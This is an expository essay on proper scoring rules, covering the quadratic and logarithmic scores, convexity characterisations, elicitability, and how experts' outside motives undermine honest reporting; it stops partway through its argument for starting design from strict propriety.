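# Proper scoring rules and honest reporting: why strict incentives for honesty are designed before motives to deceive are modelled

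## Background: paying for a belief that nobody can see

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying or grading a forecaster. It calculates a score from the probabilities the forecaster stated and the outcome that followed, and a forecaster who wants the highest score on average can do no better than state what they really believe. Meteorologists devised the first of these rules to grade weather forecasts. Economists use them to find out what people in experiments believe, and public forecasting sites use them to rank their members. Good Judgement Open, for example, uses a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Statisticians also use these formulas to fit models to data.

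A principal needs a probability but lacks the knowledge to form one, and an expert has that knowledge. The statistician Leonard Savage listed some everyday cases in a 1971 paper. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes the paper's last section at length with a commentary in Japanese. Savage's cases include whether a weatherman thinks it will rain, whether a lawyer thinks it would be better to settle out of court, and whether a geologist thinks there is oil at the bottom of a deep hole. In each case the principal wants the expert's opinion but gets only what the expert chooses to state. If the geologist says 0.6, the principal can't check whether that is the geologist's real opinion, but can eventually see whether there was oil. So the payment has to depend on the statement and the outcome, which are both public, and still give the expert a reason to report a private opinion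 truthfully.

Some vocabulary makes this exact. The expert's *belief*, written *q*, is the set of probabilities the expert actually assigns to the possible outcomes. The *report*, written *r*, is the set of probabilities the expert states. A report is honest when *r* = *q*. A *scoring rule* is a function *S*(*r*, *x*) that gives the payment for report *r* when outcome *x* occurs. The expert has to choose *r* before anyone knows *x*, and so can only compare averages. The *expected score* of a report is the average of its possible payments, weighted by the expert's own probabilities:

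*S*(*r*; *q*) = sum over all outcomes *x* of *q*(*x*) · *S*(*r*, *x*)

An expert's expected payment is the average of the possible payments, weighted by how likely the expert believes each outcome is. The expert can change the payments by changing the report, but can't change the weights at will because they come from the belief.

Treating a belief as a definite number is an idealisation. Savage thought it "by no means easy to elicit your own probabilities", because opinions are vague and first reactions often change on reflection. He hoped that practice with scoring rules would help people find out what they thought, as well as getting them to tell others.

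### A natural payment that goes wrong

Suppose a news channel asks a meteorologist for the probability of rain tomorrow and offers to pay $100 times the probability the meteorologist gives to the weather that occurs. A forecast of 0.6 earns $60 if it rains and $40 if it stays dry. The offer seems sensible because the meteorologist earns more for giving the correct outcome a higher probability.

If the meteorologist believes the chance of rain is 0.6, the honest report has an expected payment of 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $40 = $52. A report of 1, meaning certain rain, earns $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so exaggerating raises the expected payment by $8, to 0.6 × $100 = $60.

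No adjustment of the $100 would help. Measured in units of the full payment, the expected score for a yes-or-no event is

*q* · *r* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *r*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1) · *r*

where *q* and *r* now stand for single probabilities, those of rain. For a fixed belief this is a straight line in *r*, and a sloping straight line has its highest point at one end. If *q* is above one half the best report is 1, and if *q* is below one half the best report is 0. Only at exactly one half does the line go flat, and then every report is as good as every other. A meteorologist who believes 0.51 and one who believes 0.99 will hand in the same forecast. The channel has paid for a probability and learned which side of one half it was on.

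This payment is known as the linear scoring rule. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, a study of systems that estimate each week how likely it is that an outbreak has occurred, describes it as a rule that seems reasonable at first sight but is not proper. If health officials ranked their algorithms by the linear rule, an algorithm that rounded every estimate to 0 or 1 could score better on average than one that gave realistic probabilities, and the officials would install the worse algorithm. In both this case and the meteorologist's, the rule is enough to produce false reports without anyone wanting to deceive.

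### Proper and strictly proper

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the condition that the linear rule breaks. With the score taken as a reward, a rule is *proper* if

*S*(*q*; *q*) ≥ *S*(*r*; *q*) for every belief *q* and every report *r*

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when *r* = *q*. (Many recent authors, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, treat the score as a penalty and turn the inequality round. Nothing of substance depends on it.) The words "every belief" matter a good deal. A principal who already knew the expert's belief could easily write a payment that rewarded stating it, but would have no need of the expert. A rule for actual use has to favour honesty whatever the belief turns out to be.

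A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can let the expert misreport without lowering the expected payment. A flat fee is proper because every report earns the same, so no report beats the honest one, but it gives the expert no reason to be honest. A slightly less trivial rule pays $100 if the report put more than one half on what happened, and $50 if the report was exactly one half. An expert who believes 0.6 expects $60 from reporting 0.6, and also from reporting 0.9 or 1. A principal who receives a 0.9 therefore still cannot tell how likely the expert thinks the event is. Only a strictly proper rule makes every departure from the expert's belief reduce the expected payment. There are infinitely many such rules, and a theorem about convex functions describes them all.

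The literature uses the term "proper" loosely. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* writes the strict inequality but calls the rule "proper". The same passage states an assumption that other authors often leave unstated, that the forecaster maximises expected utility and that this utility comes from the score. Economists make the same kind of assumption when they call a mechanism *incentive compatible*, which means that honest reporting is a best choice for the modelled participant, though a real participant may want other things.

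### Honesty, accuracy and deception

Here, "honest" means only that a report matches the expert's belief. Accuracy depends on whether that belief matches the world, so a perfectly honest expert can still be badly wrong.

When a forecast is a probability, it is hard for an outsider to tell a mistaken belief from a misreported one. One dry day does not show that a 0.6 forecast of rain was mistaken, but a long series of forecasts can show that the stated probabilities do not match how often it rains. Brier's 1950 paper included a series of 85 rain forecasts, and when the stated chance was 80 percent or more, rain fell only about half the time. The forecasters may have believed what they wrote and overestimated the chance of rain, or they may have believed the chance was lower and written a high number to be safe. The table is consistent with both explanations. Brier took it as a sign that the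 forecasters should adjust their scale.

Honesty and accuracy are easy to confuse because a scoring rule bears on both. Winkler distinguishes two uses of a scoring rule's payoff, keeping the assessor honest and evaluating the assessor, and shows that they are incompatible for every payoff function except the logarithmic one. He attributes the conflict to the fact that the assessor chooses a report before the outcome is known, whereas the evaluator grades it knowing what happened.

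Deception also involves a listener. To deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief on purpose, so passing on a mistake in good faith does not count. Deception usually goes with a dishonest report, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a site has some oil and a 0.1 chance that it has enough to be worth pumping. Asked about "oil", the geologist says 0.6, knowing that the company will take this as the chance of a profitable well. The report matches the geologist's belief about the question asked, but it still misleads the company. A strictly proper rule applied to that question would not penalise the report.

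An expert may also shade every report and fool no one, because the listeners have learned to correct for it. Savage wrote that a client who finds an expert too optimistic will temper the expert's judgments, and that if the expert comes to suspect this, the pair may be "on the escalator to perdition", each adjusting for the other's adjustments. He also imagined a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually occurs and to nothing else. The fool may be sincere and could hardly be less accurate, yet a client who knew the pattern could work out the truth every time and would find the fool as useful as someone omniscient.

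Strict propriety guarantees only one of these relations, that the expert's report matches their belief, and only if the expert is trying to maximise their expected score.

### Where the idea came from

Brier worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasts had been contentious for decades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he described forecasters who had to choose between ignoring the grading system and giving whatever forecast would score best. He called the second choice "hedging" or "playing the system", and it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wrote that a grading scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", but he thought this standard was difficult and perhaps impossible to meet in general. Forecasts stated as probabilities seemed to him to be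 an exception.

His score takes the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for the class of weather that occurred, 0 for the others), adds the gaps up over the classes and averages over the occasions. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Saying "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored a worse 0.60. The linear rule, under which higher scores are better, reverses that order for the same occasions, giving the constant 0.3 an average of 0.58 and the constant "no rain" 0.70.

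Sources credit different people with the general idea. Waghmare and Ziegel name Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and Savage knew of no earlier reference. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to 1952, when the statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of the modern condition, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery think that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy coined the term "proper" in 1968. Savage's 1971 paper made proper scoring rules part of the theory of personal probability.

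In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the set-up of his 1956 paper involved two problems. A client who pays a weatherman for advice has to get him to state his actual probabilities, and also to carry out the same costly experiments that the client would choose. McCarthy's solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. The mathematician Andrew Gleason found an error in the case of just two kinds of weather, but by then McCarthy "had lost interest", and he never understood exactly what was at issue.

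### An expert with nothing else at stake

A condition is *necessary* for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it is enough to produce the result. Fuel is necessary for a car to run but not sufficient, because a car with a full tank and a dead battery won't start.

Strict propriety is not sufficient for honest reports. An expert may gain or lose from a report in ways unrelated to the score, such as through a bribe, a promotion, or a client who will act on the number. Any such gain or loss is an *outside motive*. The inequality that defines a strictly proper rule contains no term for it. An expert with an outside motive will weigh the loss in score from a false report against the gain elsewhere, and the definition does not determine which is larger.

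People paid a flat fee often tell the truth anyway. McCarthy suspected that society works better than the theory predicts because people want "to do what is expected of them apart from the direct reward". Honest reports can therefore occur without a strictly proper rule, but only such a rule ensures that the score by itself gives the expert a reason to prefer the honest report to every other, whatever the expert believes.

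The founders of the subject knew about outside motives. Savage considered an oil company that gives its geologist a small share of the profits and promises to act on the geologist's probabilities. The share works as a scoring rule that rewards honesty. But the geologist also wants to be kept on and promoted, and so has a reason "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy". Savage added that this complication affects every use of a proper scoring rule with a professional expert. He made the remark in parentheses, in a section called "Practical sidelights", after nine sections of mathematics about an expert without career concerns. If real experts may want to mislead, why would anyone design first for one who cares only about the score?

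## How a strictly proper rule rewards stating a belief

The first questions are what a strictly proper rule does for an expert who cares only about the score, and how strongly it does so. Under the news channel's linear payment, a step towards certainty cost the same however extreme the forecast already was. Each further step needs to cost more than the one before, and squaring the error is enough to achieve this.

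### The quadratic score

Let *x* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let *r* be the reported chance of rain. The quadratic score is

*S*(*r*, *x*) = 1 − (*x* − *r*)²

This is Brier's score turned into a reward. For a yes-or-no event his penalty is twice the squared error, so the quadratic score is 1 minus half of Brier's. An expert who believes the chance of rain is *q* expects

*S*(*r*; *q*) = *q* · [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *q*) · [1 − *r*²]

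Multiplying out the brackets leaves 1 − *q* + 2*qr* − *r*². Adding and subtracting *q*² then gathers everything that involves the report into one square:

*S*(*r*; *q*) = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on the belief, so the expert's report can't change it. The last term is zero when *r* = *q*, and any other report lowers the expected score by exactly (*r* − *q*)².

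If the channel multiplies the score by $100, a meteorologist who believes 0.6 faces these choices:

| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $84 | $64 | $76 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $91 | $51 | $75 | $1 |
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $60 | $16 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 adds $7 if it rains and takes away $13 if it doesn't. At a believed chance of 0.6 that is an expected gain of $4.20 against an expected loss of $5.20. Under the linear payment the same move would have added $10 or taken away $10, and the meteorologist would have made it. (A report of 1 is worth $60 under both payments. The difference is that honesty used to be worth $52 and is now worth $76.)

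The cost grows with the square of the gap between the stated forecast and the belief, so small misreports cost very little. Misstating a belief by 0.1 costs a dollar here, and misstating it by 0.01 costs a cent. The cost is the same in both directions, so an expert loses as much by stating 0.7 for a belief of 0.6 as by stating 0.6 for a belief of 0.7. Savage proved in 1971 that for yes-or-no events only the quadratic rule, up to a change of scale, has this symmetry.

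### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score pays ln *r* if it rains and ln(1 − *r*) if it stays dry. These numbers are never positive, so a principal who wanted to pay people this way would add a fee on top. The expected score is

*S*(*r*; *q*) = *q* · ln *r* + (1 − *q*) · ln(1 − *r*)

As *r* rises, this changes at the rate *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which simplifies to (*q* − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)). The rate is positive while the report is below the belief and negative once the report is above it, so the expected score peaks at *r* = *q*. The cost of misreporting is

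*q* · ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the meteorologist's belief is 0.6, reporting 0.6 has an expected score of −0.673, and reporting 0.7 has an expected score of −0.696, which is about 0.023 lower. Under this rule, reporting certainty without being certain always has an expected score of minus infinity. A report of 1, for example, would score minus infinity on a dry day, which the meteorologist thinks has a 0.4 chance of happening.

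With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score still depends only on the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, for forecasts of a continuous quantity and under some regularity conditions, every proper rule with this property is the logarithmic score, apart from a scale factor and an added amount that depends only on the outcome. The linear score also has this property, but it is not proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score with its sign reversed is also the loss developers use to train large language models.

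### Curves and tangents

Both scores come from the same construction, as does every other proper rule. It can be shown on a graph with the expert's belief *q* along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the expected payment up the side. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.7 pays $51 on a dry day and $91 on a wet one. Its expected payment is therefore $51 for an expert who is sure it will stay dry and $91 for one who is sure of rain, and for beliefs in between it lies on the straight line joining those two points. Every possible report has its own line. A scoring rule is in effect a menu of bets, and an expert who reports 0.7 has chosen the bet that pays $91 if it rains and $51 if it stays dry.

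An expert with belief *q* wants whichever line is highest at *q*, and *G*(*q*) denotes that height. The graph of *G* is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, so it is *convex*, meaning that it curves upward or stays straight. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give this as the reason convex functions keep turning up in the theory of truthful reporting. If the rule is proper, the line for report *r* must be among the highest at *q* = *r*. It touches the graph of *G* there and can't rise above it anywhere else, so it is a tangent.

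Written as a formula, the line is

*S*(*r*; *q*) = *G*(*r*) + *g*(*r*) · (*q* − *r*)

where *G*(*r*) is the height of the curve at the report and *g*(*r*) is the slope of the tangent there. The technical name for *g* is a *subgradient*, which allows for corners, where several lines touch the curve without crossing it and any of them will do. With more than two outcomes *g*(*r*) is a list of slopes, one for each outcome, and the dot means multiplying term by term and adding up. The theorem, in the version Gneiting and Raftery proved, states that a scoring rule is proper if and only if it has this form for some convex *G*, and strictly proper if and only if *G* is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches. (They set aside rules with infinite scores in the wrong places.)

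One direction of the proof takes a single line. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so

*S*(*q*; *q*) = *G*(*q*) ≥ *G*(*r*) + *g*(*r*) · (*q* − *r*) = *S*(*r*; *q*)

That is the definition of a proper rule. The expected loss from misreporting is the difference between the two sides, which is the vertical gap at *q* between the curve and the tangent drawn at *r*. For the quadratic score, *G*(*q*) = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), a shallow curve with height 1 at the ends and 0.75 in the middle. The tangent at 0.7 touches the curve at a height of 0.79 and has a slope of 0.4, so its height at 0.6 is 0.75. The curve's height at 0.6 is 0.76, so the gap is 0.01, which corresponds to the dollar in the table.

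A designer can also work in the other direction and build a strictly proper rule from any strictly convex curve. The payments are the heights at which each of the curve's tangents meets the left and right edges of the graph.

The theorem took some time to reach this form. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, the economist Border finds Brier's original argument hard to follow and notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper stated roughly the general theorem without a proof. Hendrickson and Buehler generalised it using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and Savage's paper of the same year treated the case of finitely many outcomes. Frongillo and Kash later asked whether a principal who could rule out some beliefs in advance would have more rules to choose from. If the channel knows that the meteorologist's belief is either below 0.3 or above 0.7, it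 gains no extra rules, because every rule that is proper for those beliefs extends to one that is also proper for the beliefs in between.

### What the payment depends on

Because the payment depends only on the report and the outcome, the rule cannot detect a lie, and a lie can still earn more than an honest report. A meteorologist who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 but reports 1 collects $100 if it rains, when an honest report would have earned $84. The rule ensures only that lying lowers the payment the expert expects, given the expert's own beliefs.

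The formula also has no term for what listeners believe, so an expert who cares about that has an outside motive. The meteorologist is paid the same whether the channel's viewers take 0.6 to mean that rain is certain or ignore it because they stopped trusting the forecast years ago.

The formula rewards gathering information as well as honesty. An honest expert's expected payment is *G*(*q*), and because *G* is bowl-shaped, beliefs near 0 or 1 earn more than beliefs near the middle. Suppose the meteorologist believes 0.6 but could look at a satellite image that would move the belief to 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. Reporting 0.6 without looking has an expected payment of $76. After looking, an honest report has an expected payment of $91 or $79, an average of $85. The image is worth $9 to the meteorologist, who will look at it if avoiding the time and trouble is worth less than that.

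Under the quadratic rule, this gain always equals the variance of the belief the expert will end up with (here 0.3² = 0.09). The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* works out the equivalent for the logarithmic rule. If the principal multiplies the logarithmic score by *b*, the expected profit from learning a piece of evidence is *b* times its mutual information with the outcome. Mutual information is the average amount by which the evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome, so *b* is in effect a price per unit of information.

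The device that solves McCarthy's first problem thus also partly solves his second, getting the weatherman to run the right experiments. If the satellite image costs $12, however, the meteorologist won't look at it and will honestly report 0.6. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe this as a general limitation, since a proper rule can make truthful reporting optimal and still pay too little for the research that would make the report worth having. An earlier paper, *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, examined when a principal could set the right incentive to learn. It found that the principal would need to know a great deal about the expert's costs, and presented this as an argument for keeping experts on staff rather than hiring consultants.

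### Why "proper" is too weak, and "strictly proper" says little about size

On the graph, a flat fee of $50 is a horizontal line. The line is convex, so the fee is proper, but it is also its own tangent at every point, so the expert earns $50 whatever they report. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, a paper on paying experts who recommend actions as well as make predictions, Oesterheld and Conitzer comment that propriety in their setting rules out bad incentives but doesn't require good ones, and they give constant payments as the example. Someone who advertises a mechanism as "proper" or "incentive compatible" may be promising only that lying earns the expert no more than honesty.

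Strictness rules out a flat $50 fee, but it allows a payment that is almost flat. Adding one cent times the quadratic score to the fee makes the payment strictly proper, because its curve now bends very slightly. A meteorologist who believes 0.6 and reports 0.7 then loses a hundredth of a cent in expectation. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, treat the distinction between proper and strictly proper rules as unimportant when the aim is to find the best rule, since a designer can make any proper rule strictly proper by mixing in an arbitrarily small amount of a strictly proper one. For a principal who worries about dishonesty, strictness guarantees that misreporting lowers the expected payment, but the loss may be tiny. Anyone who wants to know how strongly a rule encourages honesty has to look at the cost of misreporting in dollars.

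The expected loss from a misreport depends on the scale of the payments and on how sharply the curve bends near the belief. Doubling the payments doubles every loss. The loss is the gap between the curve and its tangent, which for a small error is roughly half the curvature times the error squared. The quadratic curve has a curvature of 2 at every belief, while the logarithmic curve has a curvature of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 at a belief of 0.50 and about 101 at 0.01. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.51 when the belief is 0.50 lowers the expected payment by 0.0002, and reporting 0.02 when the belief is 0.01 lowers it by nearly sixteen times as much. Under the quadratic rule, the loss is 0.0001 in both cases. A principal who asks about rare disasters might well prefer the logarithmic rule for this reason, since the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in fifty may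 determine whether to build a sea wall. However, the logarithmic rule's penalties have no upper limit, and a real expert can pay only a limited amount.

The statistician Mark Schervish found another way to describe the same choice, which Gneiting and Raftery set out. It can be illustrated with a crowd of people deciding whether to carry umbrellas. Each person has a threshold *t* and carries an umbrella if the forecast probability of rain is above *t*. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of *t*, and getting wet without one is a loss of 1 − *t*, so deciding this way minimises the person's expected loss if the forecast is accurate. The forecaster's penalty is the sum of everyone's losses, weighted by threshold. Subject to technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind, and the rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds, however short,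 carries some weight. Equal weights give the quadratic score. The logarithmic score has weights that grow without limit towards 0 and 1. A flat fee puts no weight on any threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

In this picture, a lie lowers the forecaster's expected payment because it misleads some of the crowd. Reporting 0.7 for a belief of 0.6 misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between 0.6 and 0.7, and their expected losses are small because 0.6 is close to their thresholds. The crowd is imaginary and takes the forecast at face value. The forecaster's real audience may behave differently, and its mistakes do not affect the payment.

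### Rules designed to pay for research

Infinitely many rules are strictly proper, so a principal needs another reason to choose among them. In most work on *optimal* scoring rules, the optimal rule is the one that gives the expert the strongest incentive to learn, subject to a cap on payments. Without the cap, the principal could strengthen the incentive simply by paying more.

In Li and colleagues' model, the expert chooses only whether to do a piece of research, and every payment must lie between 0 and 1. The curve of expected payment against belief that best rewards the research is a V with its tip at the expert's starting belief. Suppose that belief is 0.5 and the research would move it to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chances. If payments can range from $0 to $100, doing the research raises the expected payment for an honest report by $1 under the quadratic rule, from $75 to $76, and by $10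 under the V-shaped rule.

When the starting belief is one half, this V-shaped rule is the earlier $100-or-$50 rule, which is proper but not strictly proper. It gives the expert the strongest incentive to do the research, but no incentive to report more than which side of the starting belief the result fell on. Mixing in a little of the quadratic rule makes the payment strictly proper and only slightly weakens the incentive to do the research, but it also adds only a small incentive to report the exact result.

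To use a V-shaped rule, the principal has to know the expert's starting point. When the principal doesn't know it, the quadratic rule looks much better. Li and colleagues compared situations in which a tailor-made rule would produce the same incentive. They found that in the worst of these, no single rule chosen without knowing the starting point beats the quadratic by more than a factor of 32, which is a loose guarantee. They came to the problem through peer grading, where students mark each other's work and an instructor marks the students' marking. The obvious way to handle a rubric with many elements is to score each one separately and take the average. In an example they give, the incentive to read carefully then shrinks in proportion to the number of elements, whereas letting the student choose which single element will count keeps it steady.

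The answer changes when research comes in small pieces. In Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, an expert has to forecast tomorrow's toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and can toss it today as many times as they like at a cost of *c* per toss. Each toss shifts the expert's belief a little, and the value of a small shift depends on the curvature of *G* at the current belief. The expert stops once another toss is worth less than *c*. When *c* is small and the coin's true chance of heads is *p*, this happens after about

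√( *p*(1 − *p*) · *G*″(*p*) / 2*c* )

tosses, where *G*″ is the curvature. A V-shaped rule would do badly here, because it has no curvature away from its tip and an expert who had wandered off to one side would soon stop tossing.

Neyman and colleagues use the number of tosses to derive the average error of the final forecast, which is proportional to the fourth root of *c*. Halving the error therefore requires cutting the cost of a toss to a sixteenth or raising the stakes sixteenfold. The error is also proportional to an index that they calculate from the rule's curvature alone, after scaling all the rules to the same average payment. The index is about 0.26 for the logarithmic rule and 0.28 for the quadratic, so when tosses are cheap the logarithmic rule leaves an error around 7 percent smaller. They also derive the rule with the lowest possible index, which is strictly proper. The best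 shape for a rule depends on the aim. Liu and Saona mention a 2026 result by Wu for an expert who can choose how precisely to measure a continuous quantity, where the best rule pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

### Asking for less than the whole belief

So far the expert has reported a probability for every outcome. For a quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, that means reporting a whole distribution, but the channel may want only a single number. Whether the channel can pay the expert in a way that rewards honesty depends on which number it asks for. Statisticians call a summary of a distribution *elicitable* if some payment rule makes the value implied by the expert's belief the uniquely best report.

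The mean is elicitable. If the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the actual rainfall, the expected penalty is the variance of the expert's distribution plus the squared difference between the report and that distribution's mean. The expert can't change the variance, so they minimize the expected penalty by reporting the mean. The median is also elicitable, using the absolute difference as the penalty.

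The variance is not elicitable. Suppose one expert is certain of 0 mm and another is certain of 10 mm. Both have a variance of zero, so a rule that elicited the variance would have to make "zero" the best report for each. A third expert thinks the two amounts equally likely. For any report, this expert's expected payment is the average of the other two experts' expected payments, so "zero" is the best report for the third expert too, even though the third expert's variance is 25. The statistician Kent Osband observed in 1985 that if two beliefs share the value of an elicitable summary, every mixture of them must share it too. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) lists Expected Shortfall, a measure of financial risk, as another summary that fails this test. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes an easy way to obtain the variance indirectly. The principal asks for the mean and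 the expected square of the quantity, both of which are elicitable, and calculates the variance from them.

The mode, the single most likely value, is easy to elicit when there are only a few possible outcomes. The expert names one and is paid if it happens. For a continuous quantity, the mode is the peak of the density curve. Mixing two beliefs with the same peak leaves the peak where it was, so the mode passes Osband's test. Yet Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring rule elicits the mode if the expert's belief could have any density, as *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) recounts.

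An example shows why bounded payments cannot elicit the mode. Suppose a belief peaks at 5 mm, and we add an extremely thin, tall spike at 20 mm that holds one millionth of the probability. The mode jumps to 20, but the expected payment for each report barely changes because the probabilities barely change. If "5" paid better than "20" by some definite amount before, it will still pay better after a thin enough spike is added, even though the correct answer is now "20". The variance can be calculated from a short list of other summaries that are elicitable, but Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that the mode cannot, at least for a broad class of well-behaved summaries. Frongillo and Kash proved that the smallest interval holding a given share of the probability is not elicitable either.

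A client who asks a geologist for the most likely size of an oil field therefore can't, in general, design a payment rule that makes the honest answer the geologist's best one. The client can instead ask for the whole probability distribution, which is much more than they wanted to know, and find its peak. One strictly proper rule for scoring the whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the quadratic score to the question "will it be more than this?" at every possible threshold and adds up the results.

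## The argument for beginning with a necessary condition

Every result so far concerns an expert who cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that researchers usually develop scoring rules on that assumption, and calls it "patently false" for many real uses of forecasts. The paper's running example is a small-town mayor who asks the local forecaster for the chance of rain before planning a ceremony. The mayor will use the park if the chance is low, or rent a banquet hall owned by a relative of the forecaster if it is high.

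Adding this motive to the model takes one more term. An expert who reports *r* receives, when the outcome is *x*,

λ*S*(*r*, *x*) + *V*(*r*)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of dollars the principal pays per unit of score, and *V*(*r*) is the dollar value to the expert of everything else that follows from reporting *r*. An expert with belief *q* gains by misreporting when

*V*(*r*) − *V*(*q*) > λ · [*S*(*q*; *q*) − *S*(*r*; *q*)]

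The left side is what the false report earns outside the score. The right side is the cost of misreporting, converted into dollars.

Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster $100 times the quadratic score and will rent the hall if the forecast is 0.7 or more, and the hall's owner will pay the forecaster $5 if the mayor rents it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 loses $1 in expected payment from the mayor by reporting 0.7 but gains $5 from the owner, so the false report is profitable. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 would lose $9 to gain the same $5, and does better by reporting honestly.

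### Necessary for which experts?

A principal usually has to fix the payment rule before learning what an expert wants, and often uses one rule for many experts. Suppose the principal wants the honest report to be the single best choice for every expert in some range, whatever that expert believes. If the range includes an expert with *V* = 0, the rule must be strictly proper, because that expert's total payoff is just λ*S*. By definition, a rule is strictly proper if the honest report gives a higher expected score than any other report for every belief.

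The argument depends on the range of experts the mechanism has to serve. Strict propriety is necessary if that range includes a disinterested expert, but it may not be necessary if the mechanism is built for one particular expert with a particular motive.

An expert is disinterested if *V* is the same for every report, even if it isn't zero, so disinterested experts are easier to find than they might seem. A forecaster who badly wants a promotion still qualifies if the boss never looks at the forecasts. Computer weather models have no motives at all, but someone still has to decide which of them is best. In *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) argue that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way, and that this justifies using them whether or not anyone wants to influence a forecaster.

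Even if every available expert has some stake, as long as the stakes can be arbitrarily small, the rule must still be proper, though perhaps not strictly. If the rule rewarded a lie by some fixed amount, a small enough motive could not cancel that reward.

A principal who doesn't know which way an expert is biased can't rely on that bias to correct a bad scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster gains from a rental and another, whose cousin sells ice cream in the park, loses exactly as much from it. For any misreport, each forecaster's total gain is the gain in score plus or minus the same outside amount, so their average gain is the gain in score alone. Under the linear payment of $100, a forecaster who believed 0.6 gained $8 in score by reporting certain rain, so at least one of these two would gain $8 or more in total from that report.

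### Why it is not sufficient

For any fixed λ, a large enough outside motive outweighs the score. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport costs the forecaster at most λ in expectation, which is the loss when they are certain of rain and report that it is certain to stay dry. If λ is $100, anyone willing to pay the forecaster more than $100 can buy any report. The logarithmic rule has unlimited penalties for false certainty, but every report short of certainty has a finite expected cost, so a finite bribe can buy it.

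A small motive can also be enough, because unless *V* is the same for every report, there is some belief at which honesty is not the best choice, however large λ is. The curves and tangents from the previous section give a proof for yes-or-no events. The slope of the tangent at a report is the payment for rain minus the payment for a dry day. At a report of 0.7, the quadratic rule pays $91 for rain and $51 for a dry day, so the slope is $40. An outside gain that depends only on the report adds the same amount to both payments, so it doesn't change the slope. If the total payoff were also proper, it would therefore have a convex curve with the same slope as the original at every point. Two curves with the same slope everywhere can differ only by a constant, so *V* would have to be the same for every report.

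In the mayor's town, forecasters with beliefs between about 0.48 and 0.7 misreport. Raising λ narrows that range but never eliminates it.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a related result for reports with any number of dimensions. Honesty remains best for every expert, at every weight on the outside payoff, only if that payoff is the same for all honest reports. They credit the core of the result to Boutilier and to earlier work on decision markets, where traders forecast the effects of a choice. They add that a constant payoff would restore honesty, but a principal who wants to use the report to decide whom to approve cannot offer one, because it amounts to a decision rule that ignores the report. Likewise, if the mayor promised to use the park whatever the forecast, the forecaster would have no motive to misreport, but the mayor would have no reason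 to ask for a forecast.

### Reasons for starting with the score alone

Because the condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for every possible expert, starting the design process with it needs some defence. Authors adopt the condition more often than they argue for it, so much of the defence has to be inferred from how they use it.

One reason to begin with the necessary condition is that the principal knows the payment rule exactly, having written it, but doesn't know *V*, which the expert may have good reason to hide. *V* also changes from one expert to the next, and from month to month for the same expert. Boutilier shows that a principal who knows only upper and lower limits on the expert's stake can't in general design a payment that makes honesty optimal, because any correction for the stake might be wrong.

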